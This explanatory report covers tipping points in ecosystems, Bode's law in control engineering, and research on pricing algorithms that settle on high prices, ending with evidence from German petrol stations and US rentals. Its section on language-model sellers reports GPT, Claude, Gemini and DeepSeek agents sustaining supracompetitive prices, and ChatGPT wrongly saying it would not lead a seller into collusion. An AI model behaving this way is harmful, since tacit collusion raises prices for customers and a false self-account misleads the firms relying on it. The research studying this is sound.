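The fishery results show that the harm doesn't come only from taking more fish. The manager who smoothed the catch also raised the average catch slightly, which by itself would make collapse more likely. But the manager who smoothed only the shocks left the harvest rule alone, and the fish population still collapsed earlier. The lake manager also changed only the pattern of the shocks.

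All three models had thresholds before management was added, so the simulations show that smoothing can move a system closer to collapse if it already has a tipping point. They don't show that smoothing creates tipping points, and they give no reason to expect a collapse in a system with only one stable state. Carpenter and colleagues did not run a field experiment, and a different smoothing rule might do less damage.

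They list other drawbacks of steadiness, based mostly on earlier research. Managers learn less about an ecosystem when they never see it under varied conditions. Smoothing also hides the growing variation that can give early warning of a shift. In the Goulburn–Broken catchment in Australia, farmers built an irrigation system around valuable cash crops, and it coped well with the usual changes in weather and markets. Meanwhile, the groundwater became salty, which brought the whole region close to a threshold. As at Lake Mendocino, the system handled the disturbances people had planned for while a slower problem developed.

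### The waterbed effect

Carpenter and colleagues compare their results with Bode's law, a theorem from control engineering. Engineers also call it the waterbed effect, because a waterbed pushed down in one place rises in another.

The thermostat from the start of the report shows how this works. Its controller changes the heating each period by half the error. Suppose the weather alternately warms the room by 3 degrees one period and cools it by 3 the next. With constant heating, the room would swing 3 degrees either side of 20. With the controller, it swings 4 degrees either side, because each correction arrives one period late, when the weather has already reversed. Correcting 90 percent of the error instead of half increases the swing to about 5.5 degrees.

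The controller handles slow changes much better. The table shows how far the room's temperature swings for each degree it would have swung under constant heating, a ratio engineers call the sensitivity.

| Length of one full cycle of the weather | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 2 periods | 1.33 |
| 4 periods | 1.26 |
| 6 periods | 1.15 |
| 12 periods | 0.84 |
| 24 periods | 0.49 |
| 100 periods | 0.13 |

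Bode's law fixes the balance between the good and bad parts of this table. Stein (2003), an engineer who worked on aircraft controls at Honeywell, gives it in the form for continuous time. S is the sensitivity and ω the frequency of the disturbance:

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0, over all frequencies from zero to infinity

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where the controller helps and positive where it makes things worse, so an average of zero means the gains and losses cancel exactly. Stein compares a control engineer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. The gains and losses also cancel for the thermostat if the average is taken over all frequencies up to the fastest, which is one reversal per period.

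The theorem applies only if the system is linear, so that a disturbance twice as large has twice the effect, and its properties stay the same over time. This form covers one measured variable and one control signal. The controller must keep the loop stable, and neither it nor the process can respond to infinitely fast changes.

If the process would run away without control, the total is greater than zero, and the controller has to add more harm than it removes. Stein's example is a broomstick balanced upright on a hand. The shorter the stick, the faster it falls. He assumes a person can respond to movements of up to about two cycles per second, which makes the best average sensitivity about 2.2 for a stick one metre long, 4.8 for 25 centimetres and 12 for 10 centimetres. At such high values, a tiny mistake makes the stick fall, which is why nobody can balance a pencil this way.

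Stein argues that the law matters in practice because real equipment behaves predictably only up to some frequency. The losses have to fit below that limit, so they concentrate there, and an engineer can't spread them thinly over an endless range of high frequencies.

The law is less restrictive than the waterbed image suggests, because it fixes only the total of the logarithms, and the overall variation can still go up or down. Compared with constant heating, the thermostat makes the variance of the room's temperature a third larger if the weather changes at random from one period to the next, but much smaller if the weather changes slowly. The law also applies only to feedback. Shutting the window reduces the disturbance itself, so nothing has to get worse in return.

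The thermostat removes slow swings and adds fast ones, which is usually a good trade-off in a house. The ecosystem managers in the simulations instead removed fast swings and added slow ones, the kind that carried the model lake over its threshold.

For ecosystems, though, Bode's law is only an analogy. In the lake model, adding 0.2 to x in a clear lake with an input of 0.6 does no lasting harm, while adding 0.4 turns the lake green, so the effect isn't proportional to the shock. Carpenter and colleagues say that no theory as complete as Bode's law exists for nonlinear systems like these. They found the trade-off by simulating three models, and it may not hold in others. The law also doesn't include thresholds, so it can't explain why a collapse lasts.

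### How common is this in real ecosystems?

Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands is one of the best-documented cases. According to *Resilience of alternative stable states during the recovery of shallow lakes* (2007), the lake lost its underwater plants in the late 1960s, when phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and they came back only when phosphorus had fallen below 0.10. The study covers 30 years and finds three alternative states, one more than in the simple theory.

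Coral reefs in the Caribbean show how well a system can seem to regulate itself before it fails. Scheffer and colleagues describe how fishing had removed many of the fish that eat algae, and how sea urchins, which also eat algae, had become more numerous. After a hurricane damaged the reefs in 1981, the urchins kept the algae down and the corals began to recover. Then a disease killed most of the urchins. Few fish were left to eat the algae, which quickly overgrew the reefs. The disease set off the change, but the loss of the fish had left the reefs dependent on a single grazer.

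*Positive feedbacks and alternative stable states in forest leaf types* adds evidence from forests, combining observations from around the world with simulations. In the temperate north, forests tend to be either mostly evergreen or mostly deciduous, and the environment alone can't explain the pattern. New trees were four to seven times as common among neighbours of their own leaf type, and trees there also grew faster and survived better. A simulation using these measured feedbacks produced two stable kinds of forest, with hysteresis between them.

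It is hard to prove that an ecosystem has alternative stable states. Scheffer and colleagues consider the case strongest when researchers have seen repeated shifts, have studied the feedbacks behind them, and have a model that can explain the field data. Neither a sudden change nor a positive feedback is enough evidence by itself. An ecosystem with a single stable state can also change steeply, and a feedback may be too weak to create a second stable state, as recycling is in the model lake when b is above 2.03.

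Shallow lakes have long been the standard example, but a large study casts doubt even on them. *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* (Davidson, Sayer and colleagues, 2023) compared nutrients with chlorophyll, a measure of algae, in 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. It used data from single summers and averages over up to five years. If each lake sits in one of two states, averaging should remove the yearly noise and leave two separate groups, as it did in simulated data with two states.

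By contrast, the 99 real lakes with enough data for five-year averages formed one group along a line. Phosphorus explained about 70 percent of the variation in algae in single years and 83 percent in the averages. Davidson and colleagues conclude that algae respond gradually to nutrients, and that alternative states aren't needed to explain the pattern. They also cite a review in which very few of 135 reported freshwater regime shifts met strict criteria.

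This is strong evidence against the idea that a typical shallow lake can be either clear or green at the same nutrient concentration. It is weaker evidence against the lake model above, because x in that model is the amount of nutrients in the algae, so nutrients and algae rise together when the lake tips. The hysteresis appears only when x is plotted against nutrient input from outside, but Davidson and colleagues used concentrations in the water. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2025), a review of regime-shift research, makes this point about lake data in general. The theory concerns slow outside drivers such as nutrient input, but researchers often have data only on concentrations, so they can test it only partially.

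Rocha and colleagues accept that the evidence for regime shifts is still contested, although the largest database of them now holds more than 3,500 case studies. Researchers seldom document cases where a shift could have happened but didn't, so the database can't show how common regime shifts are.

The review also objects to how researchers sort changes into three categories: roughly linear change, reversible tipping, and tipping that is irreversible because of hysteresis. According to the review, these categories are useful for teaching, but real systems seldom fit them. A system that has always changed gradually may show hysteresis once the climate changes. Simple models of the shift from forest to savanna have a sudden jump, which can disappear when the model includes space. In the lake model, changing the single number b moves the system from one category to another.

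Whether a collapse is reversible can also depend on what people count as part of the system. Scientists once treated the loss of Arctic summer sea ice as a classic tipping point, but some now doubt this because they find no hysteresis in the ice. Rocha and colleagues argue that the loss is irreversible if the system includes the species and cultures that depend on the ice, because extinct species won't return when the ice does. On their view, a regime shift doesn't require hysteresis. A gradual change that takes longer than a lifetime to reverse can do as much harm to the people who live through it.

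Delays make it even harder to judge whether an ecosystem is safe. *Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space* (Eppinga, Pérez-Cárdenas and colleagues, 2025) models people who depend on a forest and on the species that live in it. After people clear land, the remaining species can take decades or centuries to die out. Before collapsing, the system looked stable for a long time in some simulations and seemed to be recovering from a disturbance in others. The model is theoretical, but it shows why a long period of stability is poor evidence that a target is safe.

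### What carries over to engineered systems

Bode's law fits many engineered systems better than it fits lakes, because engineers often build systems to behave almost linearly around their normal setting. The cloud service that holds processor use at 50 percent, for example, can handle a slow rise in traffic but make a rapid cycle worse if new machines take several minutes to start. The fit isn't exact, because the service can't run half a machine and has upper and lower limits.

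Hysteresis also occurs outside ecology. *Generalized Mechanism Model for Ecosystem Hysteresis* notes that researchers have observed it in magnets, combustion and collapsed financial markets. *Hysteresis and Stabillity* (2020) treats it as a general property of systems driven by an input and includes outbreaks of the spruce budworm, a forest pest, as an example. The budworm model follows different paths as the input rises and falls, even when the input changes extremely slowly, which helps to distinguish hysteresis from mere delay. A heated room also lags if someone turns the dial up and down quickly, but the lag vanishes if they turn it slowly enough.

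A computer system can get stuck in a failed state much as the lake does. Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second. When more arrive, it spends time on requests that expire before it finishes them, so it answers only 60, and users resend every unanswered request a second later. The server keeps up with 80 new requests a second until one busy second brings 150 and leaves 90 unanswered. New requests then return to 80 a second, but the resent ones raise the total to 170 in the next second and 190 in the one after, and the backlog keeps growing. The server fails above 100 requests a second, but its backlog shrinks only when new requests fall below 60.

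A server is much easier to fix than a lake. An engineer can delete the waiting requests, and the server works again at 80 requests a second. This resembles removing fish from a green lake, but it takes only a moment and costs little. A reef can't be restarted this way, and phosphorus can stay in a lake's sediment for years.

The warning from Carpenter and colleagues applies only to systems that have a threshold, which excludes the heated room because it has no second stable state. The warning is more relevant to a system with strong positive feedback, such as the overloaded server. Even there, someone would have to test whether smoothing the fast changes makes the slow ones larger, because the result comes from ecological models with their own noise.

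Some machines are unstable without constant control. Stein points out that even with control they are stable only within limits, because motors and other actuators have a maximum strength. Suppose a machine's tilt grows each second at a rate equal to the tilt itself, and its motor can push back by at most 1 degree per second. The motor can correct a tilt of 0.9 degrees but not one of 1.1. Control may look excellent until the tilt passes 1 degree. Stein gives the 1989 crash of a prototype Gripen fighter as an example of the danger, and says that part of the responsibility can be traced to its control system.

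Engineers can also test for hysteresis in a way that ecologists often can't. Proving that an ecosystem has it would require tipping the ecosystem and then bringing it back, which Rocha and colleagues call impossible and unethical in many cases. An engineer can overload a copy of the server and see at what traffic level it recovers. That works for a machine that can be copied, but a lender can't cut off a town's credit just to see whether its shops reopen.

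## How do pricing algorithms settle on high prices that nobody chose?

Real markets are hard to rerun, but economists can build a small simulated market, let pricing programs compete in it, and then force a price down to see whether it comes back up. In the best-known experiment, the price rose back to a level well above the competitive one. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through the prices they charged.

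Economists call a price supracompetitive if it is above the one that firms would reach by competing in a single round. Such a price doesn't prove collusion. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) defines collusion strictly, as keeping prices high through reward and punishment. Each firm charges a high price as long as the others do, and lowers its own price if another firm does, which makes undercutting unprofitable.

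The distinction affects how long high prices are likely to last. If the programs have not learned that undercutting would be profitable, a better program will undercut and the price will fall. But if punishment makes undercutting unprofitable, a better program is likely to keep its price high too.

### When undercutting does not pay

Suppose two sellers each pay 1 to make a unit of their product and can charge either 1.47, the competitive price, or 1.93, the price a monopolist who owned both firms would charge. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) studies this two-price market and is the source of the profits below, which are per 100 potential customers.

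| Seller's own price | Profit if the rival charges 1.93 | Profit if the rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.93 | 33.75 | 11.80 |
| 1.47 | 36.79 | 22.29 |

In a single round, 1.47 is the better choice whatever the rival does. So both sellers charge 1.47 and earn 22.29 each, although each would earn 33.75 if both charged the higher price.

Repetition can change this. Suppose both sellers follow the rule "charge 1.93 if we both charged the same price last time, and 1.47 otherwise". A seller that undercuts gains 3.04 in that period. In the next period both charge 1.47, so the seller earns 22.29 instead of 33.75, a loss of 11.46. Both sellers then go back to 1.93 because their prices match again.

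Money next period is worth a little less than money today. If a seller values it at δ times as much, undercutting doesn't pay when

δ × 11.46 > 3.04, or δ > 0.265

The main experiments use a δ of 0.95. At that value, the punishment costs 10.89, more than three times the gain from undercutting. Under a harsher rule, a single price cut makes both sellers charge 1.47 forever, which deters undercutting at any δ above 0.21.

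Both rules depend on memory and patience, because a rival with no memory can't respond to a price cut, and a seller with a δ of zero gives no weight to the response. The low price can also persist, because a seller that raises its price alone earns 11.80 instead of 22.29. Like the model lake that could be clear or green at the same input, this market can stay at either price under the same conditions.

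### Learning to collude by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues wanted to know whether programs would find such rules on their own. They used Q-learning, a standard method in which a program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted profit from taking action a in situation s and then acting as well as possible. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

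new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α is the weight on new experience. Suppose the old entry is 500, the program earns 30, and the highest entry for the next situation is 520. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, the part in brackets is 30 + 494 = 524, and the entry rises from 500 to 503.6.

The program either charges the price with the highest entry in the current row or picks a price at random to test the others. At first every choice is random. In the experiment's main setting, the chance of a random choice takes about 173,000 periods to fall to one half.

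Two programs acted as sellers and chose among 15 prices, ranging from just below 1.47 to just above 1.93. Their memory covered one period, so a "situation" was the pair of prices they had just charged. With 225 possible situations and 15 prices to choose from in each, each program's table had 3,375 entries. The programs started with no knowledge of the market.

The team tried 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which random choices faded, and ran 1,000 sessions for each. They treated a session as settled when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. Their measure of the result was the profit gain:

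profit gain = (profit reached − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent for every combination. In the main setting it was 85 percent, so each seller earned about 32 per 100 potential customers, close to the monopoly profit of 33.75. The gain fell to 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four.

The final prices differed from session to session although the market was the same each time. In 28 percent of sessions in the main setting, both sellers ended up charging the same constant price, which ranged from 1.62 to 1.97 across sessions. The other sessions ended with two different prices or with a repeating cycle. The final prices depended on the history of the two programs' interactions, including many random choices.

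### After a forced price cut

To test whether punishment kept prices high, the team waited until the programs had settled, made one seller cut its price for one period, and then let both programs continue. In sessions where both had settled at 1.78, the most common shared price, the rival responded to a cut of any size by lowering its own price about 13 percent, to around 1.54, in the next period. The seller that had cut also charged a low price in that period. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. On average, the cut reduced the seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent. Across all sessions, it failed to increase that profit in more than 95 percent of cases.

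Small price cuts provide the best evidence of punishment. After a cut from 1.78 to 1.74, both sellers lowered their prices to about 1.55 before raising them again. If prices had only been returning to a resting point, they would not have fallen further first.

In 92 percent of sessions, the programs also returned to their long-run prices from all 225 possible pairs of prices, including those in which both sellers charged low prices.

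If reward and punishment explain the high prices, prices should fall when the programs can't remember past prices or give less weight to future profits. Calvano and colleagues found that they did. Programs with no memory of past prices made only modest profit gains. When the team lowered δ, the weight given to future profits, to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80 percent to 16 percent. A gain of up to 12 percent can come merely from the spacing of the 15 available prices, which don't include the exact competitive price. Contrary to the theory, the gain rose slightly again as δ approached zero, which the team thinks happened because δ also affects how fast the programs learn.

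### A strategy or a failure to learn?

The main objection is that many of these high prices are mistakes. Den Boer and colleagues reran the experiment with only two prices so they could list every possible strategy. In 41 percent of 1,000 runs, both programs learned the matching rule from the example above, and in another 2 percent they learned the harsher rule. Yet by the end, both sellers were charging the high price about 75 percent of the time. Much of that came from pairs of strategies that were not in equilibrium, meaning at least one program could have done better by changing its strategy.

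They also showed that the forced price cut can be misleading. Suppose seller B punishes A's price cuts, but A never punishes B's. If an experimenter makes A cut its price, both sellers charge the low price for one period and then return to the high one, and A loses money. This looks like collusion, but B's program just hasn't learned that B could earn 36.79 per period instead of 33.75 by undercutting A for ever.

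The 2020 experiment included a check that would catch this case. The team calculated how far each program's earnings fell short of what it could earn with the best possible reply to its rival's final strategy. In the main setting, both programs were using a best reply in about half the sessions, and the average shortfall was only 0.2 percent, compared with 8 percent for B in the example. Den Boer and colleagues respond that a small shortfall shows only that the programs are near some equilibrium, which need not be collusive. That response is weaker when prices are well above the competitive level, because undercutting would then be profitable unless the rival reacted.

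The high prices may also depend on a crude way of learning. A Q-learning program updates only its estimate for the price it charged. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by the economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, whose programs also took into account what other prices would have earned. Those programs learned to charge competitive prices. A fairly small change in the method can therefore remove the high prices, though this doesn't show that the original programs were making mistakes.

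Another objection is that the learning takes too long to matter. At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, profits after the first 165 periods add less than 0.1 percent to a firm's discounted profit, and until then the programs choose prices almost entirely at random.

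Part of the delay is unavoidable with this method, because rewards and punishments have little effect on a rival's next price while it still picks most of its prices at random. In the two-price market, the matching rule can't sustain itself until about period 12,300.

A δ of 0.95 is unrealistic if a period lasts five minutes, since no firm discounts money by 5 percent in that time. A realistic δ would be closer to one, but in the two-price market, the share of runs that ended in collusion fell to zero as δ approached one.

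Calvano and colleagues had acknowledged that their programs learned slowly, and offered partial answers. Profits began to rise long before the programs finished learning, and firms could train them in simulations before using them. To test how much of this training would carry over, the team paired trained programs with new partners. The profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then rose again and settled somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

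In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021), Q-learning programs that set prices in turn, instead of simultaneously, could also learn collusive strategies when they had few prices to choose from. As the number of available prices grew, they increasingly ended up in price cycles that still stayed above the competitive level.

The critics have kept their main conclusion. In the later journal version of *Artificial Collusion*, they argue that both firms would have to adopt the same algorithm at the same time with the same settings, which would suggest an explicit agreement. They think competition authorities do not yet have reason to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms, except those that firms use to carry out a cartel or design to collude.

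### High prices without any punishment

Even if Q-learning is impractical, simpler programs might also arrive at high prices. Many firms estimate from their own records how sales respond to price, then charge whatever price looks most profitable. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) studied what happens when every seller does this and leaves its rivals' prices out of the estimate.

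An example with two sellers and no production costs shows the problem. Suppose each seller's sales are

sales = 100 − 2 × own price + 1 × rival's price

The competitive price is then 33.33 and the monopoly price is 50. If a seller varies its price independently of its rival's, it loses 2 sales each time it raises the price by 1. But if the two prices rise and fall together, the rival's increase brings back one of those sales, so the seller seems to lose only 1. It therefore estimates its sales as 100 minus its price, which makes 50 seem the most profitable price. Both sellers now charge the monopoly price, although neither has rewarded or punished the other.

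The prices can start moving together without any coordination. In the model, the sellers first try random prices independently. If their starting prices are similar and both above or both below the competitive price, their estimates move both prices in the same direction. That shared movement biases the next estimates, and Baek and colleagues prove that the bias lasts. For two sellers, at least a quarter of the possible combinations of starting prices lead to prices above the competitive level.

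The starting price can even become the final one. This happens when sellers start from the same average price, somewhere between the competitive and monopoly prices, with very little random variation and a very long time to adjust. If they start below the competitive price instead, they end up at the monopoly price. In the example, sellers who start around 40 stay at 40, while those who start around 20 end up at 50.

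Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, reached a more reassuring conclusion with a similar model in which sellers continue to experiment. If the random variation in sellers' prices doesn't fade, prices converge to the competitive level. If it fades too quickly, prices can settle at many different levels. In three runs of the same simulated market, prices ended near the competitive level in one, near the monopoly level in another, and in between in the third.

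The two results are compatible, because the sellers in the first model experiment only at the start. They suggest that high prices last when sellers stop experimenting too early. But each seller has a reason to stop, because a random price is usually not the most profitable one, and experimenting therefore costs money.

Wu and Zeevi also found that a seller in their model earns more by including rivals' prices in its estimate than by leaving them out. When every seller includes them, prices become competitive. It is therefore doubtful that high prices of this kind would survive among well-informed sellers, though they might where data on rivals' prices are expensive or hard to get.

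### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put them in the two-seller market that earlier researchers had used for Q-learning. Each period, an agent received its instructions, its costs, the results of up to 100 past periods, and its own notes from the previous period. It then wrote new notes and set a price. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and they didn't mention cooperation or retaliation, or that the rival was also a program.

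The main experiment used GPT-4 and two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of 300 periods for each. One version told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other reminded it that it would usually sell more by charging less than its competitor. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. With the reminder about sales, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69, against a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. With the warning about profitability, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level.

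The reminder worked without supplying new information, since agents that hadn't received it consistently answered yes when the researchers asked whether a lower price usually sells more. Telling agents to prefer early profit to later profit, which in theory should weaken collusion, hardly changed the average price.

In February 2026 the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the warning about profitability. The newer model still charged prices above the competitive level, with an average price of 1.79 and a profit gain of about 43 percent. The objection about slow learning is much weaker here, because the agents needed only 300 periods and no special training.

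The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early points in finished runs and replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The next price was 0.039 higher on average, about 9 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. When they inserted a plan to undercut instead, the price was 0.038 lower. The notes therefore influenced prices, but too little to explain most of the gap.

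The evidence that these agents actually punish price cuts is weaker than for Q-learning. Agents with the warning about profitability cut their prices by only about 1 cent in the period after a rival's 10-cent cut. The other agents responded about a fifth as much. When the researchers paired one agent of each kind, the one with the reminder about sales charged less and earned more. Because undercutting was profitable in that case, these agents were at most partly colluding under the strict definition. Fish and colleagues use a broader definition, which covers any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without humans designing them to.

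A seller could use such an agent without knowing any of this. In October 2024 the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion if it helped set prices, and it said no.

### Markets with different models

Competing shops may buy pricing tools built on different models, which could make it harder for the tools to coordinate. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this in markets with four sellers, using small models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. Each mix of models had 20 runs of 200 periods. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

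| The four sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| All Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| All DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| All GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
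| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

In most runs, the GPT sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that the sellers lost most of their customers. This, rather than hard competition, explains the negative figure for GPT. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep prices moving in nearly every run.

Mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. Lee cites another 2026 experiment, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. In the four-seller markets, which models took part mattered more than whether the market was mixed. Gemini always opened at 3.00, well above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stopped, tending to stop higher if Gemini was present. This pattern is suggestive, but only the drop in the market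 with one of each model remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and only on one of the two tests.

Once prices had settled, the sellers seldom retaliated when a rival undercut them. After period 30, Gemini sellers that had just been undercut lowered their own price in the next period only 22 percent of the time, and Claude sellers 18 percent. In the markets with Gemini and DeepSeek, the DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less than the Gemini sellers and earned more, so Gemini's high opening price helped its rivals more than it helped Gemini.

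In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices froze early on at 3.00, the sellers' opening price. Each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, yet the agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. By the experiment's demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 1.90 would have earned about fifteen times as much in that period. The sellers failed to optimise, which hurt them as well as their customers.

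These were the cheapest models each company offered, with reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level. Stronger models might notice such an opportunity, so the ranking of the four is weak evidence of how their makers' best models would behave.

### In what sense the price is a setpoint

The Q-learning market comes closest of these to having a setpoint, because its prices return to their old level after a disturbance. The programs' two tables together determine one pair of prices, or a short cycle, that the programs keep repeating, and nearly every other pair leads back to it. Neither program stores a target price, so an engineer who wanted to lower it would find 3,375 numbers in each program, no single one of which sets the price.

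The stricter test for the heated room was a lasting disturbance, such as a window left open. Calvano and colleagues forced price cuts of one or five periods, and prices recovered from both. They didn't test a lasting change in one firm's costs or demand. Den Boer and colleagues argue that a sound test should also include permanent price changes. So the experiment shows that the programs bring prices back up after brief cuts, but not that they would keep the same price if conditions changed permanently.

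High prices are less resistant to correction in the other two markets than in the Q-learning market. Sellers with biased estimates keep their prices high because they can no longer tell from their data how customers would respond if only one seller changed its price. The Gemini sellers at 3.00 had stopped changing their prices. In either market, a better-informed seller could profit by undercutting the others. In the Q-learning market, a seller that cuts its price usually ends up worse off, and even when both sellers start from low prices, their programs nearly always return to high ones.

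## Does this happen in real markets, and what brings prices back down?

Evidence is harder to get from real markets than from simulations, because firms rarely disclose which pricing software they use and researchers cannot make a firm cut its price. But studies of German petrol stations and American rental flats have found signs that pricing software weakens competition. It may do so differently in each market, and the law can deal with one of these ways more easily than the other.

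### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority, which passes the data to price-comparison apps for drivers. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) uses these reports for 2016 to 2018. According to trade publications, AI pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but the researchers had no list of the stations that used it.

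They inferred adoption from each station's behavior. For every station, they found the week of sharpest change, or break, in the number of daily price changes, the size of those changes, and the time the station took to respond to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from six a day to nine, and those with a break in response time went from 64 minutes to 54. More than half of the 3,323 adopters switched in the spring or summer of 2017, which fits the date in the trade press.

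Adopters tended to be in denser areas and to have more rivals, so a plain comparison with other stations could mislead. Brands have often helped their stations pay for new technology, and a head office's decision shouldn't depend on conditions around any one station. A station was also much more likely to adopt the software if many of its brand's other stations had. The team therefore estimated the effect on margins (the pump price minus taxes and the wholesale price) using only the part of a station's adoption that could be predicted from adoption by its brand's other stations.

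| Market | Change in margin, cents per litre |
|---|---|
| Adopter with no rival in its postcode | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Adopter with at least one rival | +0.9 |
| Two stations, one adopts | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Two stations, both adopt | +3.2 |

The average margin in two-station markets without adopters was about 8.4 cents, so the 3.2-cent increase was 38 percent. At stations without rivals, average margins barely changed and the highest prices fell slightly. Those stations should have gained as well if the software only tracked costs and demand better.

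The rise took about a year. In two-station markets where both stations adopted the programs, the estimated increase in margins was 0.6 cents in the first six months, 1.2 cents in the next six, and 3.9 cents after that. Only the last figure was significant at the 5 percent level. We would expect this delay if the programs slowly learned not to undercut each other, as in the Q-learning experiments. If they had failed to compete from the start, margins should have been high at once and perhaps fallen later.

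When both stations had adopted, the chance that one would match the other's price cut within five minutes also rose by 18 percentage points, with no similar change for price increases. A station gains little from a price cut if its rival matches it within minutes. In markets without adopters, the usually more expensive station was the cheaper one on about 10 percent of days. This undercutting almost disappeared when both stations had adopted.

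The main weakness is that the largest effect comes from a small number of markets. Of nearly 1,300 postcodes with two stations, only about 100 had two adopters, and the 95 percent range for the estimate is about 0.8 to 5.6 cents. The result also depends on the comparison between brands, because a simpler analysis found almost no effect on margins. If a brand changed its pricing policy in other ways while it introduced the software, the estimate would include the effects of those changes too. As a check, the team predicted adoption from local broadband quality instead of brand, and again found higher margins.

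The result also held when the team changed how it identified adopters. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), written by two of the team's members, summarises the final version, in which the team used four signs of adoption and flagged about 20 percent of stations instead of 30. Adoption raised margins by about 15 percent overall, and by almost 40 percent in markets of two or three stations where all had adopted. The study still cannot show what the programs were doing, because the team never saw them.

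### One adviser for many sellers

The German data also don't show whether rival stations used the same software. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to find out, because the answer affects what a regulator should do. Separate programs may adapt to each other's prices, as they did in the simulations. But if one vendor advises both stations, its software can raise both prices without any learning. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the vendor as the hub.

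The two sellers in the earlier example, who have no production costs, earn 2,222 each at the competitive price of 33.33. A vendor that advises both and maximises their combined profit would recommend the monopoly price of 50, at which each earns 2,500. The vendor needs only the demand formula, and neither seller needs a memory of past prices. But the sellers have to follow the advice, even though either could earn about 2,812 by cutting its price to 37.50 while the other stayed at 50.

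In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) identified which pricing software American landlords used by gathering information by hand from conference surveys, press releases and social media. They combined this with yearly rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 for buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. The two dominant programs were YieldStar, from the Texas company RealPage, and its competitor Lease Rent Options, which RealPage bought in December 2017. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings and all of the top 20 management companies had adopted such software. Managers reportedly accepted 80 to 90 percent of the rents it recommended.

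The software helped tenants during the recession of 2008 to 2010, when buildings that used it charged lower rents and filled more flats than similar buildings without it. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, buildings that used it charged higher rents and had more empty flats than similar buildings. Higher rents in a boom are therefore poor evidence of coordination, since software that only responded faster to the market would also raise them.

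Calder-Wang and Kim then looked at neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same program. Adopters there charged higher rents and had more empty flats. Faster responses alone can't explain this, because they should move rent and occupancy in the same direction. But unmeasured differences in costs could explain it.

To separate coordination from costs, they built a model of renters' choices in ten cities. In the model, a typical building that raises its rent by 1 percent loses about 3.3 percent of its tenants, but if every building in the data raises its rent by 1 percent, they lose only 1.3 percent. Landlords who acted together could therefore charge more. The researchers calculated the markup that landlords would choose if each maximised its own profit, and the markup if all users of a program maximised their joint profit. They then subtracted each markup from the actual rents to get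 two sets of implied costs. Under the right assumption about how landlords set rents, unexplained differences in the implied costs should be unrelated to conditions that affect demand and markups but not costs.

For 2009 to 2017, this test favoured joint profit maximisation among users of each program, with test statistics of 2.93 for RealPage and 2.67 for Lease Rent Options (values above 1.96 are significant). It found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. This suggests that the coordination came from sharing a vendor, since programs that learned from rivals' prices would have no obvious reason to treat another vendor's clients differently.

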